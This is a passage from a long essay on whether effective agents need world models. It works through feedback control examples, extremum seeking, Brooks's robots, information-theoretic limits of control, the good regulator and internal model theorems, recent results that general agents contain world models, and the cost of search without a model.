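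Delay makes the requirement stricter. Suppose each reading is one adjustment old. With a true effect of 1.5, the controller sets the power to 20 units, still receives the original reading, a shortfall of 20 degrees, and adds another 20 units. The errors are 20, −10, −40, −25, 35 and 72.5, and the swings keep growing. With this delay, the true effect has to be less than the assumed effect, whereas without delay it only has to be less than twice the assumed effect. If the readings are two adjustments old, it has to be less than about 0.62 of the assumed effect. The later the feedback arrives, the more accurate the model has to be, or the smaller the corrections have to be.

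Corrections should also be smaller when readings are noisy. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd (2004) analysed a controller that subtracts its measured error from the state of the system. If the true error has variance P and the sensor noise has variance N, the best correction is P/(P + N) of the measured error. Suppose that the temperature error and the thermometer's noise both have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Correcting by the full measured error replaces the old error with the thermometer's, so the standard deviation stays at 2 degrees. Correcting by half reduces it to 1.41 degrees. The same halving removed the disappointment in the optimiser's curse, and here too it requires knowing how noisy the measurements are.

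### Planning again after every step

The heater has one number to adjust, but a robot or a refinery needs a sequence of actions. Engineers often handle such problems with model predictive control. The controller uses its model to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, measures where the system has ended up, and plans again from there.

For example, suppose a boat has to reach a jetty directly across a river in ten steps, but its model leaves out the current, which carries it 3 metres downstream at every step. If the boat follows its original plan, it lands 30 metres from the jetty. If it plans again from its current position after each step, the last plan corrects for all the earlier drift. The boat then misses by only the last step's 3 metres, provided that it is fast enough to make the corrections. The model stays just as wrong throughout, but each error grows for only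 one step before the boat measures its position again.

Carrying out only the first step of each plan also makes the controller more cautious. The faulty model in the Wall task predicted half the true movement, which corresponds to a heater with twice the assumed effect. A planner with that model that tried to cover the whole distance in one step would overshoot by the full distance every time. If it instead spread the journey evenly over five steps and made a new five-step plan after each one, in open space it would cover two fifths of the remaining distance each time, rather than the intended one fifth, and approach the goal without overshooting.

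The method still relies on the model to choose a good first step. It also needs a measurement after every step, enough time to plan again and a system in which no single step is fatal. Measuring a robot's position doesn't correct its model of the building. If the model leaves out a glass door, the robot walks into the glass, measures its position and plans the same walk again. To get past the door, it has to revise the model, or at least try something other than what it planned.

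### Finding the best setting without a model

The controllers described so far have a known target, but often the best target is unknown. For example, an engine runs best at some setting, but the engineers may not know which. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) describes extremum seeking as one of the oldest methods for this problem. The controller constantly makes small changes to the setting and moves it in whichever direction improves the result.

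Suppose an engine gives 100 − (x − 5)² units of power at setting x, but the controller doesn't have this formula. At x = 3, the controller tries 2.9 and 3.1 and measures 95.59 and 96.39 units. Power rises with the setting, so the controller raises it. At x = 7, the same test would show power falling as the setting rises, and the controller would lower the setting. Dividing the 0.8 difference in power by the 0.2 difference in setting also gives the slope, 4 units of power per unit of x. If the controller repeats the test and moves by a tenth of the slope each time, the setting goes from 3 to 3.4, 3.72 and 3.98, and gradually approaches 5, where power is highest.

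In practice the controller usually adds a small continuous wave, a·sin(ωt), to the setting. If Q(x) is the performance at setting x and Q′(x) is its slope, the measured output is approximately

y = Q(x) + Q′(x) × a·sin(ωt).

The controller multiplies y by (2/a)·sin(ωt) and averages over time. The first term averages to zero, because the wave is positive as often as it is negative. The second averages to Q′(x), because sin² averages one half, so a little multiplication and addition is enough to find which direction increases Q.

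Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, traces the method to the French engineer Maurice LeBlanc, who proposed it for electric railways in 1922. Miroslav Krstic and Hsin-Hsiung Wang gave the first rigorous proof for general nonlinear systems in 2000. They showed that, on average, the controller follows the slope up to a point near the optimum, and that engineers can make the remaining distance as small as they like by adjusting the test wave. Engineers had by then used the method for decades without much idea of why it worked, which supports the case for trial and error.

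The proof requires the system to settle quickly compared with the test wave, and the wave to be quick compared with the gradual movement of the setting. Otherwise the controller can't match each change in the output to the change in the setting that caused it. The proof also requires an optimum near enough for the controller to climb to. If the engine's output has a small peak at a setting of 5 and a much higher one at 50, a controller that starts at 3 will stop near 5.

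In 1958 an engineer objected that extremum seeking would be impractically slow for systems with many adjustable parameters and several time lags, and that future controllers would need more and more accurate models. Oliveira replies that history turned out differently, since industry still uses extremum seeking because it requires so little knowledge of the system. But this continued use is compatible with the objection, which was about difficult systems. Oliveira's own method for dealing with delays seems to support the engineer on one point, because it adds a predictor, and Oliveira notes that predictors are always based on a model. The controller estimates the curvature of the performance function from its test wave, but it has to know the length of the delay in advance.

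By the definition used here, the slope in extremum seeking is a very small world model, although engineers call the method model-free because nobody has to supply a model beforehand. The slope predicts that a slightly higher setting will give slightly more power. It is accurate only close to the present setting, so the controller keeps replacing it as the setting moves. The controller does not need an accurate model of the whole engine because it acts only on the small part it has just tested.

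### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, wanted to apply much the same idea to intelligence in general. At the time, many AI researchers were trying to turn sensor readings into a symbolic description of the world and then reason about it. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that a robot hardly needs such a description, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail. The difficulty, he added, is to sense it in the right way and often enough.

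His first robot, Allen, used sonar to detect obstacles. It treated each echo as a force pushing it away, stronger at close range, and moved in the direction of the combined push. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something appeared right in front of it. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then hurry away without hitting anything. A second layer of control made it head in a random direction about every ten seconds, and a third made it look for distant places and move towards them.

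Tom and Jerry, two toy cars, did something similar with far less computation. Each had four sensors that detected only whether something was within a set distance, and its program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. The cars wandered about, avoided obstacles and followed moving objects. One layer of the program drove the car towards its target while another stopped it from hitting anything, so the car followed at a distance even though the program had no rule for doing so.

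Frequent sensing was enough for these robots when everything that mattered was within range of their sensors. But avoiding obstacles kept pushing Allen off course, so its third layer had to keep track of how far the robot had really travelled and send corrections. This meant storing a little information about something that Allen's sonar couldn't detect. None of the tasks that Brooks describes for Allen, Tom or Jerry required comparing two routes to a place out of sight, or working out what an action would lead to before taking it. Sensors can show a robot where every chair in a room is now, but they can show what happens when the chairs are moved only after someone moves them.

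Brooks also argued from the history of life. Single-celled organisms appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, whereas people invented agriculture only about 12,000 years ago. He inferred that sensing and moving are the hard part and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. He considered the opposite explanation, that progress sped up because symbols are so powerful, and rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. But that comparison was limited to the robots of 1990. How long evolution took to produce an ability may indicate how hard the ability is to build, but it is weak evidence of how much the ability adds once an animal has it.

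### What a bit of observation can buy

If sensing can replace so much modelling, one would like to know how much control a given amount of sensing makes possible. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, answered a version of this question in 2000. They measured success by the reduction in entropy, which is uncertainty about the state of a system, in bits. A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has 1 bit of entropy, and a machine with eight equally likely states has 3. Their theorem is

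reduction with feedback ≤ best reduction without feedback + information gathered.

The information gathered is the number of bits that the controller's action reveals about the starting state. An action that doesn't depend on the state reveals none.

Suppose the lamp's only control is a button that switches it between on and off. If someone who can't see the lamp presses the button, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off. Someone who can see it has 1 bit of information and can make sure it ends up off, which removes 1 bit of entropy. If they misjudge the lamp one time in ten, they have only 0.53 bits of information and remove only 0.53 bits of entropy. But if the lamp also had an "off" button, a person could remove the whole bit without seeing the lamp. This is why the theorem has to add the best result without feedback.

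The heater gives a similar result. Suppose the temperature error is equally likely to be anywhere in a 16-degree range, and the thermometer shows only which of eight 2-degree bands it is in, so the reading carries 3 bits. If the controller has an accurate model of its heater's effect, it can shift each band to the target. The final error then lies within a 2-degree range, an eighth of the original, which is a reduction of 3 bits. Without the thermometer, the controller could shift the whole range but couldn't narrow it.

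The proof groups together all the cases in which a controller with a sensor chooses the same action. Within each group, the controller behaves exactly as if it had no sensor, so it can't reduce the entropy by more than the best controller without a sensor could. The sensor only sorts the cases into groups, which on average reduces uncertainty by the amount of information gathered.

*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, stresses that "best reduction without feedback" means the best reduction from any starting distribution, not necessarily the one the controller faces. Suppose a machine has 32 states, numbered from 0. If a controller enters the number of the present state, the machine resets to 0. If it enters any other number, the machine jumps at random to one of the states from 1 to 31. The machine starts in one of two states, with equal probability. A controller that observes which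 one has 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. A controller that has to guess is wrong half the time, and raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 3.5. One bit of information therefore leaves the final entropy about 3.5 bits lower than guessing would. The theorem still holds, because a controller without a sensor could do better from another start. If the machine were certain to be in one particular state, the controller could leave the entropy at zero, so the best reduction without feedback is 0.

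The theorem also sets a minimum on the information needed to control an unstable system. If small errors double at every step, a controller needs at least 1 bit of new information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. To keep the state within an interval of a given width, it has to measure to within half that width. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) develops related ideas for turbulent flow and uses them to reduce drag along a wall.

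Someone can reduce entropy and still fail at their aim, though. If the aim is to save electricity, always leaving the lamp on fails, yet it removes as much entropy as always leaving it off. Touchette and Lloyd note that control requires more than limiting entropy.

A researcher in agent foundations asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can make possible, and conjectured that the answer was one. Here "bits of optimisation" meant how much one can learn about the controller's goal from the outcome, or roughly how wide a range of outcomes the controller can reliably choose between. This measure differs from a fall in entropy, but the two agree in the lamp example, where a person who sees the lamp can choose between on and off, which is 1 bit.

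The researcher then found a counterexample. Suppose a device transmits any million-bit message, but only for a sender who enters a 50-bit password, and otherwise transmits a zero. Without the password, a sender has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of guessing it, and can convey about a billionth of a bit on average. With the password, the sender can convey the full million bits, so each bit of the password unlocks 20,000 bits of choice. By the entropy measure, the password achieves almost nothing, because without it the output was nearly always zero and so already predictable.

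The answer therefore depends on how optimisation is measured. Information about the state can make the outcome more predictable only within Touchette and Lloyd's limit, but it can widen the choice of outcomes by far more than one bit for each bit observed. Producing one particular message out of all those possible would also count as about a million bits on Yudkowsky's measure, if every message were assumed to be equally likely beforehand.

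### Knowing the state and knowing the rules

One reader thought that locks of this kind were artificial and that the world as a whole doesn't work like one. The researcher replied that small amounts of knowledge often have enormous effects. For example, knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process lets people make vast amounts of fertiliser. The reader answered that this was knowledge of how chemicals behave in every factory, whereas the theorem and the conjecture are about the present state of a particular system, such as what is in a tank, which a chemist who knows the right catalyst still has to find out.

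This distinction limits what the theorem can show about whether a controller needs a model. If a controller removes more entropy than any controller without a sensor could, it must have information about the present state. *Proof Explained* points out that this information isn't enough for success, because the controller must also choose actions that suit how the system behaves. It lists a theorem about whether a controller models that behaviour as further work. Two older results, the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle, come closer to addressing that question.

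The heater whose true effect is −1 shows why information about the state isn't enough. Its thermometer is as good as the one in the successful case, but the errors double with each adjustment because the controller assumes that more power warms the room, when more power cools it. A single reading can't reveal this, however precise it is, but the controller could learn it by comparing readings from before and after a change in power. If it adds one unit and the temperature falls by 1 degree, it can change its assumed effect from 1 to −1. If the readings are exact and the effect stays constant, its next adjustment brings the room to the target.

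## Do theorems show that effective agents must contain a world model?

A heater controller built as if heating cooled the room will never reach its target temperature, however accurate its thermometer is. Effective control therefore seems to require some knowledge of how a system behaves, and several researchers have tried to prove that this holds for all effective controllers or agents. The resulting theorems rest on very different assumptions, and "model" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them, so they don't settle the matter in favour of models, although people often cite them as if they did.

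### The good regulator theorem

The most famous attempt to prove that effective agents must contain a world model is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps results steady despite disturbances, such as an airport's control tower or the brain of a hunter aiming at a passing pheasant. Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone who designs a regulator has to make a model, and that a brain has to learn by forming models of its environment. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) notes that the 1970 paper has over 1,700 citations and that readers dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

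Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than their paper's title. They measured success by entropy, so a regulator is optimal if no other regulator could make the outcome more predictable. They proved that the simplest optimal regulators always take the same action when the system is in the same state.

The proof is short. In one state, a regulator might sometimes take an action that leaves a room warm and sometimes one that leaves it cold. If warm rooms are the more common outcome overall, always choosing warmth in that state would make them more common still, and the outcome would become more predictable. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state. It may mix actions with the same outcome, but this is needless complexity, and a regulator without it has exactly one action for each state.

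Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are a function of the system's states. However, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that this function can be constant. For example, someone who always presses the lamp's "off" button without looking is an optimal regulator. By this standard they are a model of the lamp, even though they don't know whether it was on.

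A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 critique by the researcher John Wentworth, gave a more absurd example about a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that fights the rubbish succeeds only some of the time, so the outcome varies. A regulator that does nothing gets filthy streets every time, which counts as "good" because it is perfectly predictable. Another reader replied that "good" in this theorem only meant good at keeping things regular.

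Conant and Ashby also considered it inferior to correct errors after they occur, because this always leaves some variation. For example, a cow's brain has a centre that makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools, but the blood has to cool first. Normally the cow's nerves detect cold air at the skin, and its body responds before the blood temperature falls. Their objection is weak if the variation is small. But to act early, the cow's body has to produce roughly the right amount of heat for a given chill, and this is closer to an ordinary model than anything in the theorem.

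### Remembering before knowing the task

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, noticed that the original proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. He first dropped this assumption by letting the regulator see only clues about the state. An optimal regulator without needless variation then acts the same way whenever two sets of clues support the same probabilities for the state. It behaves exactly like a regulator that estimates the state and then chooses an action. But it may not estimate anything, because a fixed table listing an action for each set of clues would behave the same way.

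Wentworth got a real model by making the regulator store information before it learns its task. Suppose a caretaker looks at two lamps, one upstairs and one downstairs, then goes to a basement with a separate button to toggle each lamp. Later, someone phones to say which lamp must be off. If every call is about the upstairs lamp, the caretaker has to remember only whether that lamp was on. If the call could be about either lamp, the caretaker has to remember both.

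The caretaker may also need to remember how sure they were. If they saw the upstairs lamp through fog, remembering that it was probably on is enough to decide whether to press the button. But if some callers instead offer a bet that is worth taking only when the caretaker is more than 80% sure, the caretaker also has to remember whether they were 70% or 99% sure.

Wentworth proves the general version for a regulator that meets four conditions:

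- It makes the best possible decisions, given what it has observed.
- It receives some information first and its task later, and has to store whatever it will need from the earlier information.
- It stores as little as possible.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that, whenever two sets of observations support different probabilities about the system, at least one task has a different best response.

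The regulator then stores the equivalent of the exact probabilities that its early observations support. This is a model in the ordinary sense, and the regulator needs it because it must store information before it knows how it will use it.

The theorem depends on each condition. With two "off" buttons, the caretaker could do every switching task without remembering anything, because the best response would never depend on the lamps. With unlimited storage, a regulator could record everything it saw and work out the answer when the task arrived. The requirement of perfect decisions is the most restrictive, because the theorem doesn't cover agents that make mistakes, as all real agents do. A reader of the post compared the early observations to a neural network's training data, the stored information to its weights and the later task to a new image to classify. The comparison is helpful, but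 no real network decides perfectly or stores only the minimum information it needs.

### The internal model principle

In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) proved a separate result from control engineering. It applies to linear systems, where effects are proportional to their causes. A regulator that removes the error completely, and still does so after small changes in the system, needs both feedback from the quantity it controls and an internal model of the pattern that the disturbances and the target follow over time.

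The heater shows why. Its controller stores the current power setting and adjusts it after each reading, which is enough to cancel a constant chill. Suppose instead that the weather cools the room by a further degree between each adjustment and the next, and that the controller is set as if a unit of power adds 1 degree when it adds 1.5. The room then settles at two-thirds of a degree too cold, because each correction lags the weather by one step.

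To remove this error, the controller has to add extra power at every step without waiting for the room to cool. It can learn the right amount, two-thirds of a unit, by adding up a small share of each remaining error. It then contains a model of steady cooling. But its estimate of the heater's effect can still be wrong, because the principle requires a model only of the disturbance.

Requiring regulation to survive small changes rules out settings that work only by luck. A heater with no thermometer, fixed at exactly 13⅓ units of power, would keep a room 20 degrees warmer in constant weather, but it would miss the target as soon as it weakened slightly.

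Wonham (2018) proposed that the principle should hold for a very wide class of systems, linear or not. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out what a general version has to assume:

- The disturbances come from an environment that neither the controller nor the system it controls can influence.
- From any starting point, the system eventually reaches its target states and stays in them.
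- Once it is there, the controller runs on its own, without reacting to new readings.
- Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system.

Under these assumptions, the controller's internal states follow a simplified version of the environment's states, as the hands of a clock follow the sun. Baltieri and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that the controller runs on its own, and find the one-to-one match between environment and system hard to justify. The theorem doesn't apply to a controller that must keep reacting to gusts of wind to hold a room within a degree of its target. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation for agent foundations researchers, says that "every word needs a footnote" in the usual summary of the result.

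The principle is about removing errors entirely. A householder who doesn't mind being two-thirds of a degree too cold doesn't need a model of the weather. The boat that replanned its route after every step also got close to the jetty without a model of the current.

### A doorstop with beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as readings arrive. They call a regulator good if, from at least one set of starting conditions, everything stays within acceptable limits indefinitely.

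For example, suppose a room warms by 1 degree per step when the heating is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. A thermostat turns the heating off when it reads 22 degrees and on when it reads 20. Once this cycle is under way, the heating is on only when the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, and off only when it is at 21 or 22. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees. If the next reading is 22, the thermostat turns the heating off and its "belief" becomes that the room is at 21 or 22 degrees, which is again true.

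The same theorem implies that a doorstop has a belief, which amounts to "the world is in one of the states in which this door stays open". This belief never changes, because a doorstop has only one state. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Because a model can be trivial, they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers of regulators have to start by building a model.

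They also stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the regulator. This makes the theorem nearly irrelevant to whether optimisation needs a world model, because a world model has to be inside the system. A doorstop contains nothing that would let anyone predict what a door will do, so an observer who describes the doorstop's beliefs must already know how the door behaves.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

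The theorem by Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind is the most relevant to azsantosk's claim. It assumes success at many different goals rather than steady results, and it shows how accurate the model must be.

The agent acts in a world with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions, and always knows which state it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent's policy determines its next action from the goal and the history so far.

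The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, on the next step or at any later time. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, and a goal can also allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

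The agent can be imperfect. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would deal with the broken machine 50% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.2 must do so at least 40% of the time. This is a regret bound, which guarantees that a system does at most a stated amount worse than the best possible policy.

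Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can work out an estimate of P, without any other information about the world, and that

error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

A perfect agent has δ = 0, so for P = 0.5 and n = 201 the error is at most √(0.5/200) = 0.05. If the agent is half as successful as possible, δ = 0.5 and the limit rises to √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. The table gives the limit for other cases with P = 0.5.

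| Depth of goals | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 2,001 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 20,001 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.05 |

A limit of 0.5 is no restriction here, because no estimate can be more than 0.5 away from a true probability of 0.5. But an agent whose success rate is 1% of the best possible on goals 20,001 steps deep must contain as much information about P as a perfect agent with goals 201 steps deep. So even agents that usually fail must have accurate models if their goals are long.

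The model can still miss rare events. If P is 0.01, the error bound for a perfect agent with goals 201 steps deep is about 0.01, as large as P itself, so the agent might treat something that happens once in a hundred attempts as impossible.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a door opens half the time when a robot pushes it. Someone gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most 30 times in its next 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then have the door open more than 30 times. It has to press one of the buttons before it pushes the door. The door will almost certainly open more than 30 times, so a good robot presses blue. If the number in the goal is 70 instead of 30, a good robot presses red.

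The questioner raises the number step by step and notes when the robot's choice changes. Blue succeeds 54% of the time when the number is 49, and red does when it is 50. A perfect robot therefore switches to red at 50, and dividing 50 by the 100 pushes gives 0.5, the true probability. Each push adds two steps to the goal, one for getting back to the door and pushing it and one for the result. The button press adds one more, so 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201.

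A less competent robot switches at a less exact point. With δ = 0.5, it may pick an option that is only half as likely to succeed as the other. It still has to press blue up to 47 and red from 52 onwards, so it first presses red somewhere between 48 and 52. In this example, its choices reveal the probability to within about 0.02. The theorem's limit of 0.07 is larger because it has to hold in every case.

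Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the world. This doesn't require seeing the agent's internal workings or knowing how it learned.

For agents concerned only with the next step, however, Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect success puts no limit on any of the probabilities. Suppose the red button is the best way to open a door at once. An agent has to know this, but not whether the red button works 90% of the time and the blue one 80%, or 9% and 8%. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be perfect, so the agent's choices would reveal nothing about the probabilities. A single step requires only a ranking of the available actions, but goals with many steps require the agent to weigh up how often things happen.

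Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement and used a simplified version of the procedure to extract a model from each. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 and 0.031 with goals up to depth 600. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

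However, these agents already had an explicit model, which they learned from experience and used to choose actions. The experiment shows that the extraction works, but not that agents trained without a model end up with one. For agents with only 500 steps of experience, the average error stayed at about 0.155 however deep the goals were. This is probably because their own models were that inaccurate, and the extraction can only recover what an agent knows.

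### New goals and changed worlds

All of this assumes that the world stays the same and only the goals change. In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related theorem about agents that adapt to changes in the world. They showed that an agent that copes with a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of what causes what.

Suppose pressing a button makes a boiler and an indicator light come on together. As long as nobody alters the wiring, that is all an agent needs to know to achieve its goals. But if someone removes the light, the agent has to know whether the boiler switches on the light or the light's circuit switches on the boiler. According to Richens and colleagues, the two theorems together show that adapting to a changed world takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

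### Agents that act at random or can't see

Richens and colleagues' proof covers only agents that never choose at random and always see the true state. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

The result is weaker for agents that can choose at random. A robot that flips a coin between the red and blue buttons picks the better one half the time, so it is always at least half as successful as possible at these goals. Its failure rate is therefore at most 0.5, even though it knows nothing about the door. Cifuentes has to assume that δ is below 0.5, so that the agent must favour the better option when the difference is large. For 100 pushes of a door that opens half the time, his limit on the error is about 0.07 at δ = 0 and 0.12 at δ = 0.4, compared with 0.05 and 0.065 for agents that never randomise.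 Randomising can thus replace some of the knowledge an agent would otherwise need, although an agent with δ = 0 must still be as successful as possible.

His result for agents with poor senses holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This seems paradoxical, but it is possible because the goals have no time limit. An agent can wander at random until it happens to reach the door and push it the required number of times. It only has to decide intelligently which button to press at the start, and for that it needs to know how often the door opens. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing.

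Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. An agent to which everything looks the same could then be optimal without knowing anything about the door. He adds that penalising slow agents might also make the result false. Both points matter because real goals usually have deadlines, and people mostly judge success by what they can observe.

He also uses goals with only two alternatives to show that far fewer goals are enough. For example, the robot might have to choose between the door opening on the first push and the door staying shut seven times in a row. If the door opens 20% of the time, seven failures are slightly more likely, at 21%, so a perfect robot would choose them. Eight failures have a probability of only 17%, so if the alternative were eight, it would choose the door opening on the first push. These two choices are enough to calculate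 that the door opens between about 19% and 20% of the time. As the goals get deeper, the error falls faster than in Richens and colleagues' guarantee.

These examples make the theorems less surprising than the papers' titles suggest. The goals in the proofs are essentially bets on how often something happens, and an agent that bets well on every door has to know the odds. An agent could be good at fetching, carrying and cleaning but still bet badly, and then neither proof would apply to it. Still, practical goals often contain similar bets. The maintenance robot has to judge whether a repair is likely enough to work or whether to look for an engineer instead. Richens and colleagues expect that the result could also be proved with many other sets of tasks.

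### What is left for trial and error

Richens and colleagues say their theorem rules out a "model-free path" to general agents, and they contrast it with Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. They are right about what a successful general agent ends up containing, but it doesn't follow that trial and error fails.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with a single goal. Suppose a robot only has to get through the door, with no deadline. Pushing until the door opens succeeds every time, whether the door opens on 90% of pushes or 10%, so you can't infer the odds from the robot's policy. Extremum seeking is a similar case, since the controller only has to find the best setting of one engine.

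The proof also depends on the robot having to press the red or blue button before it pushes the door. If it could first push the door 200 times and count how often it opened, it could choose almost as well as a robot that knew the odds from the start. The agent in the proof needs a model because it must commit to a choice before it can experiment. Many real decisions are like this, but a company can sometimes run a small pilot before choosing a strategy.

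The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that is still learning. If the agent fails completely at even one of the goals, δ is 1 and the theorem sets no limit on the error. So an agent can begin with no useful model, fail repeatedly and become competent. The theorem applies from that point, however the agent learned. The agents in the experiment learned their models from random movement, and Conant and Ashby had already allowed that a model might develop "as the regulator was improved". Trial and error can therefore be how a general agent acquires its model.

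Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could in principle have an enormous table with the right action for every goal and history, and never predict anything. It would still contain a world model as defined here, because someone else could calculate the probabilities from the table. So a policy implicitly contains a model if it works well enough for a sufficiently varied set of long goals. But azsantosk had in mind an agent that searches its model for good plans, and the theorem doesn't require any search.

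Within these limits, the theorem supports azsantosk's view and quantifies the "strong correlation". It would apply most naturally to a tax adviser who can give good advice to hundreds of clients with different aims at the first meeting. That adviser must know a great deal about how the tax office responds to what people do. A company that files a similar return every year and adjusts it after each response has one aim and gets feedback, so the theorem doesn't show that it needs the same knowledge.

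Richens and colleagues make a similar distinction. They connect their result with zero-shot tasks, in which an agent has to succeed on its first attempt. An animal that had to solve their either-or tasks this way, perhaps because failure could kill it, would have to satisfy the regret bound and would therefore need a model. They also accept that in some domains it isn't feasible to learn an accurate enough model in advance. An agent there has no guarantee of succeeding at new long-term goals, so it has to keep learning while it acts, and it can learn only as fast as the results of its actions arrive.

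## How much slower is search without a model?

How long a search takes without a model depends on how many trials it needs. A shopper choosing between six brands of soap can try them all. But a footbridge has thousands of variables, since engineers can change the position, thickness and material of every beam. Even 100 variables with two options each give about 10³⁰ designs, far more than anyone could test.

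### One useful direction among thousands

A researcher in agent foundations used an imaginary slope to estimate how quickly this slowdown grows. The researcher started with the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds food by swimming in a random direction, continuing if the food gets more concentrated and trying another direction if it doesn't. This works well in a puddle, which has only three dimensions. A design has a dimension for each thing that someone can vary separately, so a bridge has thousands.

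Suppose a slope has n dimensions but descends along only one and is flat along the others. A searcher who takes one step along each dimension takes n steps, only one of which helps. This wastes two-thirds of the effort in three dimensions and 99.9% in a thousand. Similarly, an engineer who changes struts at random will probably change hundreds of sound ones before reaching the failing one.

A bacterium does better than a search that tries one axis at a time, because it swims in random directions. A step in a random direction changes every coordinate slightly, and typically moves the searcher about 1/√n of the step's length up or down the slope, where n is the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, that is about 3% of the step, compared with 0.1% for trying axes one at a time.

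The researcher accepted the mathematics but said it applies only if the effort of a test depends on the distance moved. A bacterium uses its energy on swimming and very little on measuring the food. Engineers must build or simulate a whole bridge for each test, whether they have changed it by a millimetre or a metre. A bridge also has no natural unit of distance, because nobody can say how many millimetres of thickness equal one grade of steel.

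This reply isn't quite enough, since an engineer can change all 1,000 struts a little in a single test. The better reason for pessimism is that real slopes curve. Suppose that the quality of a design depends only on its distance from the best one, so that the designs form a round bowl with the best at the bottom. The engineer picks a random direction and moves to the best point along it. If θ is the angle between that direction and the direction of the bottom, then

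new squared distance = old squared distance × (1 − cos²θ).

The average of cos²θ is 1/n, so with 1,000 dimensions each attempt removes about a thousandth of the squared distance, and halving the distance takes about 1,400 attempts. Only short steps help, because a random step goes mostly sideways, and in a bowl moving sideways soon makes the design worse.

An engineer who knew the direction of the bottom would reach it in one attempt. Measuring that direction takes 1,001 tests, one of the present design and one more for each variable. Knowing how a system works inside can make the direction much easier to find. People who train neural networks know exactly how a network computes its output, so they can work backwards through the computation and get the slope for every weight at once. This takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network, however many weights it has, whereas measuring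 the slopes separately for a billion weights would take a billion runs. Training therefore needs no model of the outside world, but it is fast because the programmers have a perfect model of the network.

### The dispute over simulated annealing

One reader suggested simulated annealing as a counterexample. This method starts with large, almost random changes and gradually accepts fewer that make the design worse. Engineers use it to design computer chips, which have enormous numbers of variables. The researcher replied that annealing can get past slightly worse designs on the way to better ones, but it still needs designs to get generally better as the search approaches the good ones. If the best design is in a small region surrounded by much worse designs, annealing will almost certainly miss it. It also needs a great many fast, accurate tests.

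The researcher seems right about this. Chip designers can run so many tests because a computer evaluates the candidates, and a program that evaluates a chip before anyone builds it is a model. Annealing in a simulator is therefore search within a model. Someone also has to write the simulator, and it must be accurate for designs nobody has thought of yet, because the search may reach any of them.

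The reader then claimed more broadly that all reasoning is annealing. Experts have rules about which designs to try, the reader argued, but people found those rules by trying things, and at some point everyone chooses between rules more or less at random. The researcher granted much of this but answered that mixing new attempts with old ones that are kept is no help in choosing which of a thousand directions to try next.

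Someone in a maze can find the exit by wandering, but knowing where the walls are saves them most of the walking. If a line of walls with only one gap separates them from the exit, every successful route goes through that gap, so they can rule out thousands of other routes without trying them. This is true even if they first learned about the walls by bumping into them.

### What partial knowledge buys

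A little knowledge can save most of the trials. Suppose a machine has 30 on-off switches and one best setting. There are 2³⁰ possible settings, or about 1.07 billion. Engineers who know nothing about how the switches relate to each other have to try every setting to be sure of finding the best one, which takes about 2,000 years at one trial a minute.

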